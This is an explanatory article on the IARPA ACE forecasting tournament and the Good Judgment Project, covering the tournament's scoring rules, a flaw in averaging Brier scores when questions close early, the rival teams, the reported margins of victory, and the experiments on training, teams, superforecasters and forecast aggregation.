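# The IARPA ACE forecasting tournament and the Good Judgment Project's win, 2011–2015

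## How the tournament worked: goals, teams, questions and scoring

Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited volunteers, asked them how likely various world events were, and combined the answers into an aggregate forecast, a single probability for each possible outcome. The sponsor scored all five teams on the same questions by the same rule. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. Much of what people now believe about "superforecasters", the volunteers with the best records, comes from this contest.

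The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored the tournament. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and funds outside research. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the announcement that opened the bidding on 30 June 2010, sets out the tournament's terms. The program's name comes from intelligence agencies' use of "estimate" for a forecast and "contingent estimate" for a conditional forecast.

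IARPA reasoned that many events that matter to national security have too few past cases to fit a statistical model, so forecasting them requires judgment. Research on judgment had found that a formula combining many independent opinions does better than single experts or deliberating groups. Two ways of combining opinions had proved hard to beat. One was the plain average, which the announcement calls an "unweighted linear opinion pool". The other was the prediction market, where people trade contracts on events and the price serves as the forecast.

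Jason Matheny, who managed the program, briefed bidders six weeks before the announcement. In that briefing, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, Matheny (2010) described the agencies' official forecasts as typically qualitative and said that individual analysts or small groups made them, generally without quantifying their disagreements.

A few studies had beaten the plain average by giving more weight to some people's judgments, such as those of people with a good record or a certain cognitive style. Nobody had yet tried this with detailed data on a large number of forecasters. ACE was meant to do so, and IARPA ruled out bids that offered only a plain average or an ordinary market.

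### The rules

The contract ran for one base year, with three more years at the government's option. IARPA warned that it would not renew teams that offered "only minor enhancements", and after the second year it kept only the Good Judgment Project.

Each team had to beat the average forecast of a benchmark group, a separate set of forecasters whom the government's test team recruited and weighted equally. The targets were a 20 percent improvement on that average by the end of the first year, 35 percent by the end of the second, 50 percent by the end of the third and more than 50 percent in the fourth. The final program was shorter and a little less ambitious than Matheny's earlier sketch, which ran for five years with targets rising to 65 percent and beyond.

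The choice of benchmark affects how every later result should be read, because a team differed from the benchmark group in its volunteers, website, training and formula all at once. If a team won by 50 percent, no one could tell from the score alone how much of that came from its formula and how much from better recruits.

IARPA asked bidders to explain how their volunteers would resemble intelligence analysts, and cautioned that a method that depended heavily on one particular crowd would probably fail inside the agencies. It also required each team to recruit its own people and make them promise not to forecast for any other ACE team. This kept the teams' crowds separate, but they could still differ in makeup. The Good Judgment Project's crowd was not an average one. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports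 that entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, and that almost two thirds of the participants had some postgraduate training.

Teams could reward accuracy only with tokens such as certificates, medals and pins, not with money. They could pay volunteers for their time, provided that the sums were small and uniform. The Good Judgment Project paid everyone who met the minimum of 25 questions $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second, regardless of accuracy. It also published leaderboards, which seem to have motivated people who spent hours a week forecasting more than the money did.

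Within those limits, the teams were free to decide how to ask for judgments, how to combine them, what feedback to give and how to score individual volunteers. IARPA wanted the finished software at the start of the fourth year so that it could test the methods with real analysts and on problems it chose itself. The announcement also set targets for how well users understood the forecasts: an average test score of 85 percent in the second year and 95 percent in the third. This part of the program has had much less lasting influence.

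### The teams

The archived program page, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists five prime contractors:

- Applied Research Associates
- Charles Stark Draper Laboratory
- George Mason University
- Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group
- University of California, Berkeley

Only two of these are universities, although Mellers and colleagues describe all five groups as "university-based". George Mason University (2011) announced a $2.2 million contract for a team called DAGGRE, and Draper led a team called SPADE. Applied Research Associates recruited the public through a website called Forecasting ACE, as Discover's *US intelligence agencies want to crowdsource the future* reported at its launch.

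The Good Judgment Project was the Berkeley team, led by Tetlock, Mellers and Don Moore of Berkeley's business school. Some accounts call it Penn's team because Tetlock and Mellers were both at the University of Pennsylvania by the time of the 2014 paper. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, for example, describes them recruiting 20 or 25 students and faculty at Penn, with groups from Rice University, Hebrew University and elsewhere joining later.

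### The questions

IARPA planned to send out about 100 questions a year. Shortly before each year's contest, each team nominated 50 questions, along with the references that would settle the answers, and the program manager decided which questions everyone would get. The topics were deliberately varied. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) mentions the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

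The first year of forecasting ran from September 2011 to April 2012, and the second from June 2012 to April 2013. Mellers and colleagues count 85 questions that closed and were scored in the first year and 114 in the second. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 500 events over all four years. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418. Most had two possible answers, and others had three to five. Some were conditional, which is what "contingent" refers to in the program's name.

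One first-year question asked whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012". The wording was meant to cover every way a prime minister could leave office, so that nobody could dispute the answer. Berlusconi resigned on 12 November 2011, and the question closed with a yes, seven weeks before its deadline. If he had stayed in office, it would have closed with a no at the end of the year.

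Another question, released on 9 September 2011, had more than two possible answers: "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" It was settled when Vladimir Putin took the oath on 7 May 2012. The difference in timing between these two questions matters for the scoring. An inauguration has a scheduled date, whereas a resignation can come on any day and ends the question when it does.

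### The Brier score

IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. The score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others). It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance of happening and a 10 percent chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.50 either way. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so one miss at 90 percent adds as much to the total score as 81 hits at 90 percent.

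The Brier score is also "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is 70 percent, forecasting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.42. Forecasting 90 percent gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, and so does forecasting 50 percent.

ACE teams submitted a new forecast every day, so their daily scores had to be combined into one number. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes the official procedure. It averaged the daily Brier scores over the days each question was open, then averaged the results across questions, with every question counting equally.

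If a team says 60 percent for the first five days of a ten-day question and 90 percent for the last five, and the event happens at the end, its daily scores are 0.32 and then 0.02, which average 0.17. A team that had said 90 percent from the start would have scored 0.02. The rule thus rewards being right early, which an intelligence agency would want. Because all questions have equal weight, a day on a question that lasts a week counts about fifteen times as much as a day on one that lasts 102 days.

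Each target was a percent improvement, measured as the gap between the benchmark group's average score and the team's, divided by the benchmark group's average. If the benchmark group averaged 0.40, a team would need an average of 0.32 to meet the first year's target, 0.26 for the second and 0.20 for the third.

A forecaster can improve their score by 50 percent without being right more often, just by putting a higher probability on the right answers. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always puts 55 percent on the right answer scores about 0.40, and one who always puts 68 percent on it scores about 0.20. Merkle and Hartman scored four unnamed ACE forecasting systems on 76 questions, and the results ranged from 0.320 to 0.353, so the best system was only 9 percent better than the worst.

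### The early-closing flaw

The Brier score is proper for a single forecast, but the average of a question's daily Brier scores is not proper when the event itself can end the question early.

An artificial case shows why. An event can happen only on day 1, with a true chance of 20 percent. If it happens, the question closes at once. If it does not, the question stays open for ten days in all, and from day 2 the forecaster can report 0 percent and get a perfect score each day. What probability should the forecaster report on day 1?

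Call the day-1 report p. If the event happens, day 1 is the only day there is, and the question's score is 2(1 − p)². If it does not happen, the day-1 score of 2p² goes into an average with nine zeros, which shrinks it to a tenth. The expected score is therefore

0.2 × 2(1 − p)² + 0.8 × 2p²/10,

and the p that makes this smallest is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 71 percent. A forecaster who honestly says 20 percent can expect a score of 0.262. One who says 71 percent can expect 0.114, which is 56 percent better, for a forecast that is wildly wrong. Mistakes on the high side get diluted by the quiet days that follow, while mistakes on the low side do not. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) gives the general principle: multiply a proper score by a factor that depends on the outcome, and it stops being proper.

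ACE did have this flaw, because it averaged accuracy only over the days a question was open. The 2010 announcement was ambiguous about this. It promised to average accuracy until "the time the forecast expires", which could mean the day the event happened or the deadline originally set. But Merkle and Hartman report that teams supplied forecasts until the event occurred or the deadline passed, whichever came first, and that the formula divides by the number of days the question was open. The Berlusconi question had exactly the form vulnerable to this flaw. Questions with a fixed date, such as the Russian one, were mostly safe.

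Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved the point for Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that uses the same kind of average. In their main example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year. The opening forecast with the best expected score is 74 percent. In a more extreme example, an event has a 1 percent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and they give the best forecast as 99.86 percent. They mistakenly entered the 1 percent as 1, and the correct figure is about 88 percent, which is still far above the event's actual chance.

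The incentive to exaggerate is weaker on most real questions. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening and, if it isn't going to happen, the forecaster will know by halfway through the question period. Sempere and Lawsen find that the best forecast to report is then 75 percent, which improves the expected score by about 11 percent. They also include a chart of the Good Judgment Open crowd's forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, which started out suspiciously high. They don't think anyone inflated the forecasts on purpose, and one chart isn't enough to establish that the scoring rule was the cause.

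Dividing by the number of days the question was scheduled to run, rather than the number it actually ran, fixes this problem. In the ten-day example, the day-1 score then counts for a tenth regardless of when the question closes, and the best forecast to report is again 20 percent. The drawback is that questions that close early count for less, and people who forecast them correctly may feel cheated.

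IARPA apparently had the chance to make this change. Good Judgment Inc., the company that later grew out of the project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during ACE and that other participants voted not to correct it. This is only the winner's account. If it is true, the project wanted a fairer rule but also knew about the flaw while it was tuning its own formulas.

All five teams and the benchmark group faced the same scoring rule, so nobody had an advantage by design. But a team that adjusts its formula to whatever scored well last year will fit the rule's quirks along with any real insight, even unintentionally. The benchmark group's plain average had nothing to adjust, so some of a team's margin over it could have come from this tuning. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this affected the project's findings about extremizing, the practice of pushing an aggregate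 forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, though they are unsure and guess that the effect was small. Rescoring the old forecasts over the scheduled number of days would show how large the effect was.

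## How far the Good Judgment Project beat the benchmark and its rivals

Judging by their papers, the four losing teams worked mostly on formulas for combining forecasts. Some of their methods were clever, and several were similar to the winner's.

### What the other teams tried

George Mason University's team, DAGGRE, built a prediction market under a contract the university valued at nearly $8.2 million if IARPA funded all four years. Traders moved the market's current probability up or down, without needing a partner for each trade, and gained or lost points depending on whether the new number was closer to the truth. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) gives the scoring formula. Moving an event's probability from p to p′ earns points in proportion to ln(p′/p) if the event happens and to ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Before scaling,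 raising an estimate from 40 to 80 percent earns 0.69 points if the event happens and loses 1.10 if it doesn't.

About a year after the market opened, DAGGRE began letting traders bet on how events depend on each other, which made it unusual. Robin Hanson, an economist on the team, gave an example in *Combo Markets, Live!*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A trader who thought that chemical weapons use in Syria would draw in foreign armies could assume the first event and then edit the probability of the second. Suppose the market gives chemical weapons use a 10 percent chance, and foreign fighting a 20 percent chance if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of foreign fighting is then 6.5 percent. If a trader raises the 20 percent to 60 percent, the overall chance rises to 10.5 percent. If other traders later raise the chance of chemical weapons use to 50 percent,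 the software raises the chance of foreign fighting to 32.5 percent without anyone trading on that question.

A prediction market needs traders, and DAGGRE had only about 300 a month for about 100 open questions. During the second year, Hanson wrote in *Wanted*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that most of the market's value came from "a few dozen of our thousands of participants", and that the main lesson of ACE so far was to have an elite crowd. The Good Judgment Project reached the same conclusion and acted on it. In its later experiment, reported in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), the choice between elite and ordinary forecasters mattered much more than the choice between a market and a prediction poll, where people state probabilities directly. So DAGGRE probably did not lose just because it ran a market.

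Applied Research Associates' system, ACES, asked forecasters for probabilities and weighted their answers. Turner and Steyvers used its early data to try two models that allowed for differences in forecasters' skill and corrected systematic distortions in their probabilities. Budescu, who also worked with Turner and Steyvers, proposed different weights with Chen in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*. They compared the crowd's score with and without each person, and kept only the people who improved it. Someone who copies the crowd's average may score well but adds nothing, so this method gives them no weight. They found that it beat unweighted averages in data from 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events.

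Through its SPADE system, Draper asked volunteers whether an event would happen, how probable it was, what other people would predict, and how their own forecast would change if they knew everything the others knew. Someone who expected no change was claiming to know enough already. In *A Sequential Procedure for Aggregation of Expert Judgment Forecasts*, Irvine, Prakash and colleagues tested a simpler rule that needed only the probabilities. It counts how many forecasters lean each way and sets the forecast to 0 or 100 percent once one side is far enough ahead. On 72 first-year questions, this scored 0.171. Using 15 or 85 percent instead improved the score to 0.154, but they picked those values after seeing how the questions turned out, so the gain would probably shrink on new ones.

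Draper's forecasts also went stale because few of its volunteers ever updated them. Irvine and Regan, in *Temporal Perceptions and Heuristic Adjustments In Short-term Forecasts*, used software to update them automatically. If a volunteer gave an event a 60 percent chance with 40 days to go, and it hadn't happened after 20 days, one version of the method cut the forecast to 30 percent. A gentler version, which assumed the event had the same chance of happening each day, cut it to 37 percent. Both versions did well on questions where the event didn't happen, but much worse than the plain average on the three where it did.

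Jacobs's team, INFORMED, used voting. Each forecaster's favorite answer got one vote, and an answer's share of the votes became its probability. If ten people all say 70 percent, the average is 70 percent but voting gives 100 percent. In *Characterizing and Aggregating Agent Estimates*, Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues use a coin example to explain why going beyond the average can be right. An event happens if at least three of five coins land heads. The first three coins show two heads and one tails, so the event fails only if both remaining coins land tails, and its probability is 75 percent. Three forecasters have each seen a different one of the first three coins. The two who saw heads say 69 percent, and the one who saw tails says 31 percent. Every forecast is below 75 percent, so no weighted average of them can reach it.

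This is one of the best arguments for extremizing, but the vote fell outside the range of the individual forecasts in only eight of 7,038 daily forecasts on 99 questions. It favored the right answer all eight times, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. When voting and averaging favored different answers, each was right half the time.

So at least three of the four rivals tried to correct an average that was too close to 50% or otherwise distorted, and extremizing in the broad sense was not unique to the winner. The teams also discussed their methods with each other. Hanson reported from a symposium in the second year that it helped to convert probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) before averaging, and then to correct for over- or underconfidence. This method closely resembles the formula that the Good Judgment Project credits with much of its success.

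The University of Michigan and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are often named among the losers, but neither is on IARPA's list of prime contractors. The names come from *Superforecasting* (2015), the popular book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, and almost certainly refer to members of the Jacobs and Draper teams. Scott Page of the University of Michigan co-wrote the Jacobs paper, and the Jacobs group was based in Ann Arbor, the university's home town, according to its appeal for volunteers on SciStarter, a citizen science website. Drazen Prelec of MIT belonged to Draper's team. He had invented a way of scoring people partly on how well they predict other people's answers, and his lab's page, MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, mentions a "Draper-MIT forecasting project" under ACE. Before the contest, an MIT group that included Prelec had told other bidders it was open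 to joining their projects.

### The published margins

*Superforecasting* gives the largest figure for the project's lead over the benchmark group. Kokotajlo (2019) quotes the passage in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The US government published its account in *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a case study in a federal toolkit on crowdsourcing. The project's spin-off company, Good Judgment Inc., gives its figures on a web page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, along with a quotation from Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA.

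| Margin | Published by | Whose forecasts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in year 1, 78% in year 2 | *Superforecasting*, 2015, in Kokotajlo | The project's | Official control group |
| 60% | *Forecasting tournaments*, 2014 | The project's best formula | Plain average of volunteers working alone without training |
| "as much as 60%" | Mellers and colleagues, 2019 | The project's best formula | Plain average of a control condition |
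| "more than 50%" | Steven Rieber of IARPA, undated, in Longterm Wiki | The project's | Control group |
| About 70%, and more than the other four teams' improvement combined | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, undated | The project's | Benchmark group |
| 40% | *Forecasting tournaments*, 2014 | The project's best formula | Other teams |
| 30–70% | *Superforecasting*, 2015, in Kokotajlo | The project's | "University-affiliated" rivals, including Michigan and MIT |
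| 35–72% | Good Judgment Inc., undated, in Longterm Wiki | Simple median of the superforecasters, year 2 | Every other team |

The winners or their company published most of these figures. The two exceptions both come from the government and aren't fully independent of each other, because the case study lists Rieber as its contact. IARPA does not appear to have published a table of all five teams' scores. The nearest thing is a chart on Good Judgment Inc.'s website.

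Some figures have also changed meaning. The company's website gives 35 to 72 percent as the lead of the superforecasters' simple median. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company, later used the same range for the lead of Good Judgment as a whole. The slip may not matter much, since the company describes the median as "virtually indistinguishable" from the project's best formula.

A bigger problem is that "control group" can mean two things. In the book, it means the government's official benchmark group. *Forecasting tournaments*, by Tetlock and colleagues, describes a control group of forecasters "randomly assigned to a working-alone, no-training condition", which sounds like the project's own volunteers. If so, the paper's 60 percent measures what training, teams and formulas added to one crowd. The book's figures also include any difference between that crowd and the government's.

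The 78 percent figure looks too high. Kokotajlo puts the project's combined forecasts at a Brier score of about 0.13, and notes that equal odds on every answer would have scored 0.53 on the second year's questions. If 0.13 was 78 percent below the benchmark group's score, the benchmark group scored 0.59, which is worse than equal odds and hard to believe for an average of many people's forecasts. Margins of 50 to 60 percent imply a benchmark score of 0.26 to 0.33, which is much more plausible. However, the 0.13 is approximate, and the official scoring may have covered a different set of questions.

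The claim that the project improved more than the other four teams combined also seems inconsistent with the other figures, although the following arithmetic does not appear in the sources. If the benchmark group's score is 100, a project that is 78 percent better scores 22. If that is 35 percent better than the nearest rival, the nearest rival scores 22/0.65, or about 34, a 66 percent improvement on the benchmark. If it is 72 percent better than the weakest rival, the weakest rival scores 22/0.28, or about 79, a 21 percent improvement. Together, these two rivals' improvements total 87 percent, more than the project's 78, without counting the other two teams. If "combined" means a sum, the figures can't all describe the same comparison.

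The case study's own figure of 70 percent gives the project a score of 30, the nearest rival 46 and the weakest rival 107, which is 7 percent worse than the benchmark. The claim could then be true, but only if the two middle teams' improvements on the benchmark added up to less than 23 percentage points. Perhaps "combined" refers to something else in the case study, such as one forecast pooled from all four teams.

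The 35 to 72 percent range also implies that the weakest rival's score was 2.3 times the strongest rival's. But the four unnamed ACE systems that Merkle and Hartman scored were within about 10 percent of each other. Either those systems did not come from four different teams, or the gaps between teams depended heavily on which questions were counted.

All the sources agree that the project won easily. Its lead of more than 50 percent over the benchmark group is well supported, because both IARPA's manager and the winners report it. Its lead over the nearest rival was probably about a third, but only the winners report that figure.

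### Why IARPA dropped the other teams

Good Judgment Inc. says IARPA dropped the other four teams from ACE in 2013 because the Good Judgment Project's lead was so large. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reported that, by the end of the first year, the project had reached the accuracy IARPA required for the final year.

IARPA may not have dropped all four rival teams for missing the yearly target. If the Good Judgment Project beat the benchmark by 60 percent and its nearest rival by 35 percent, that rival beat the benchmark by 38 percent, slightly more than the second year's target of 35 percent. IARPA may have dropped that team because the Good Judgment Project was so much better.

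According to the federal case study, four of the five teams also struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters, because the work took about an hour a week. The Jacobs paper covers about 165 forecasters. DAGGRE had about 300 users a month, and Draper had 900 to 1,000 active participants and called recruiting experts "a challenge". Mellers told Luckbox that the Good Judgment Project had between 3,000 and 4,000 forecasters in each of the first two years, which she put down to better access to people who could supply volunteers. These counts don't all measure the same thing, but the differences are large.

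Going from 1,000 people to 3,000 improves a plain average only a little, but a large crowd is much more useful to a team that wants to pick out its best members. The project put the top 2 percent of its forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams of 12. The top 2 percent of DAGGRE's monthly users would have been six people. Education probably mattered less, because Draper's volunteers were highly educated too. Among them, 88 percent had finished college and more than half had advanced degrees.

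The Good Judgment Project did not obviously pay its forecasters more than DAGGRE did. DAGGRE gave out $3,000 a month in $50 gift cards, in proportion to how active people were. Spread over 300 users, this came to about $120 each per year, not far below the $150 that the Good Judgment Project paid in its first year. But DAGGRE had only 60 cards a month, so most users got nothing in a given month, and one commenter on Hanson's blog complained that it was "rewarding mere activity with real money". The Good Judgment Project paid the same sum to everyone who answered enough questions. It reported losing only 7 percent of its forecasters in the first year and 3 percent in the second. The flat payments, the teams, the feedback and the prospect of becoming a superforecaster may all have helped to keep people.

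Eva Chen, who was a postdoctoral researcher on one of the losing teams, told Popular Science that each time a question closed she could see the Good Judgment Project beating both her team and the crowd. Her team had concentrated on algorithms. She came to think the project did better because it worked on the forecasters first, training them, putting them in teams and tracking their accuracy before it combined their forecasts. Her account fits the rivals' papers, but she isn't a neutral witness, because she joined the project after her own team closed and later became Good Judgment Inc.'s chief scientist.

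George Mason's team lost its place in the geopolitical contest but kept its IARPA funding. DAGGRE's members presented the change as a new direction, telling users that the market would continue but move from geopolitics to science and technology, according to the announcement quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013). Hanson wrote more bluntly in Overcoming Bias' *Announcing*, "DAGGRE is dead, and SciCast is born." Slides for the new market by Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, *SciCast*, carry the same IARPA contract number as DAGGRE's technical paper, *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012). IARPA also had a separate program for science and technology forecasts, which its *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* scheduled for June 2013 to June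 2015.

The contest between the five teams stopped after two years, but ACE itself ran for all four, and IARPA funded the Good Judgment Project until 2015. Accounts often say that IARPA ended the tournament early, which is true only of the team contest. Mellers and colleagues write that the project won "by a wide margin each year", but in the last two years it competed against control groups and intelligence analysts instead of its original rivals.

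The third year had 161 questions, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. Near the end of that year, Tetlock and Elaine Rich, a pharmacist and superforecaster, appeared on National Public Radio, and 20,000 people signed up for the fourth and final year. Many of them quit when they found out how much work forecasting was, and by the end of the fourth year the project had about 5,000 forecasters left. That year the project also gave its superforecasters their own prediction market, which was about as accurate as the formula that combined everyone's stated probabilities.

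## What made the forecasts better: the experiments inside the winning team

The evidence about which of the Good Judgment Project's methods mattered comes from experiments on its own volunteers, because the contest between teams could not show this. The project randomly assigned how each person would work, so the groups were alike on average at the start. If trained forecasters then beat untrained ones by more than chance would explain, the training is the likely cause. Mellers and colleagues reported the results of the first two years in 2014.

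### Training and teamwork

The first year began with 2,246 people. Each received scenario training, probability training or no training. The courses took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

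The project also assigned each person to one of four conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market. Team members got extra coaching in how to explain their forecasts and criticize each other's, so the experiment tested teams and this coaching together.

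Leaving the market aside, both training and company helped. Probability training worked better than scenario training, which worked better than none. Teams did better than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, and those people did better than people who worked entirely alone. In the second year the project dropped scenario training and the crowd display, and put 60 of the first year's best forecasters into elite teams. These are the second year's average Brier scores (0 is perfect) on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

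| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained teams scored 28 percent better than untrained people working alone, and teamwork accounted for more of the difference than training did. On yes-or-no questions, that is like giving the right answer a 63 percent chance instead of 56 percent. Training had a statistically clear effect only in the middle period that year, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. But some of the "untrained" people had taken scenario training the year before, which would make the effect of training look smaller.

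*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tracked the effect of the training over all four years. Among people working alone, the trained scored 10 to 11 percent better than the untrained in the first year, 12 percent better in the second, 6 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. This is a good result for less than an hour's teaching, though the differences are small in absolute terms. In the last year, the trained scored 0.35 and the untrained 0.38.

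The analysis included only people who answered more than 30 questions, which may have undone some of the random assignment. In the first year, 152 untrained people passed this threshold, but only 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training, although the groups were probably about the same size at the start. If the less committed trainees dropped out, the rest would look better regardless of what the course had taught them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mellers and colleagues found a benefit in the same year without the threshold. Trained newcomers also scored better than untrained ones in each of the last three years, but the difference was never statistically significant. Those groups were small, with 44 to 119 people in each.

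Chang and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of ten principles they had used. The forecasts that cited comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past events, had the best scores. The political science part of the course showed no such benefit. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

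Forecasters who start from a good comparison class can still be surprised. On 1 September 2011, they were asked whether a deadly clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had happened in a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This result is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five.

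The reason teams helped is less certain. People who posted more comments in their teams were somewhat more accurate, and *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. But the project did not assign people to be talkative or cooperative, so good forecasters may also make good teammates.

### Superforecasters

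The project chose the top five people from each of the twelve groups as its first superforecasters. The superforecasters then beat every other group by a wide margin. In the middle two weeks of a question, they scored 32 percent better than trained regular teams.

Much of the superforecasters' advantage came from resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. They also had better calibration, which means that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. If 30 percent of all the events happen, someone who says 30 percent every time has perfect calibration but no resolution.

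If the top 2 percent had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that forecasting is at least partly a skill. But the superforecasters also got better teammates and a flattering title that year, which could have improved their scores enough to hide some decline.

The project did not leave a random half of its best forecasters in ordinary conditions, so nobody can separate the effect of picking them from the effect of putting them together. *Forecasting tournaments* leaves open how well they would have done without the title of superforecaster, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done with similar encouragement. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), Mellers and colleagues call them "partly discovered and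 partly created", which seems right, but we can't tell from the experiment how large each part was.

Superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. Frequent updating matters because forecasts go out of date. Across the project, when people declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth.

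Project researchers also looked for traits associated with accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 forecasters over the first two years and found that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time. The more accurate forecasters had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Chang and colleagues also found an effect of cognitive ability, but no significant effect of open-mindedness or grit.

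### How the project combined its forecasts

*Forecasting tournaments* credits the project's formula with a 35 percent improvement over the plain average, and recruitment, training, and teams or markets with about 10 percent each. The recruitment figure compares the project's volunteers with those of other teams, so it did not come from random assignment. The figure for the formula doesn't need random assignment, because researchers can compare two formulas on the same forecasts. But they risk choosing the formula that happened to fit past questions best.

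Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, describe giving some people more weight, giving recent forecasts more weight, and extremizing the result. The project first weighted people by tests of intelligence, personality and knowledge, which helped least of the three steps. It later used their track records, a scheme that "amplified those who were more skilled", as Pavel Atanasov told Penn Almanac in *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. Later evidence supports using track records. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used language models to score the written reasons of the project's forecasters. These scores helped predict who would be accurate, but the previous year's accuracy was a better predictor.

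To favor recent forecasts, the project reduced each forecast's weight exponentially as it aged, usually with a time constant of a couple of days. With a constant of exactly two days, a forecast keeps 37 percent of its weight after two days and 5 percent after six. Suppose three people answer a question, and the first has a record good enough to count double:

| Forecast | Weight for record | Age | Weight for age | Combined weight |
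|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | Today | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 days | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 1 | 6 days | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The plain average is 52 percent, but the weighted average is 70 percent. The last step puts this number, p, into the formula

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a sets the strength. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.6, 70 percent becomes about 90 percent, because the formula raises the odds of 7 to 3 to the power of 2.6, which gives about 9 to 1. A forecast of 50 percent stays where it is. Ungar and colleagues used values of 3 to 4, which would turn 70 percent into 93 to 97 percent.

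Moving the crowd's forecast from 70 to 90 percent improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.02 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.62. The change improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70 percent happen more than 80 percent of the time.

A crowd's average forecast is likely to be too cautious. Suppose half the crowd has followed an election closely and gives a candidate a 90 percent chance, while the other half knows nothing and says 50 percent. Both answers are sensible, but the average is 70 percent. Asking people how much they know doesn't solve this. Ungar and colleagues found that people were poor judges of how much they knew relative to the rest of the crowd.

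An average can also be too cautious when everyone is well informed, as in the Jacobs team's coin example. Suppose two people start out thinking that a war is 50 percent likely. One learns of troop movements that raise the odds to 3 to 1, and the other learns of failed peace talks that do the same. Each now forecasts 75 percent, so their average is 75 percent. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The formula gives the same answer when a is 2. If both people had read the same article about the troop movements, 75 percent would be right and extremizing would make the forecast too high.

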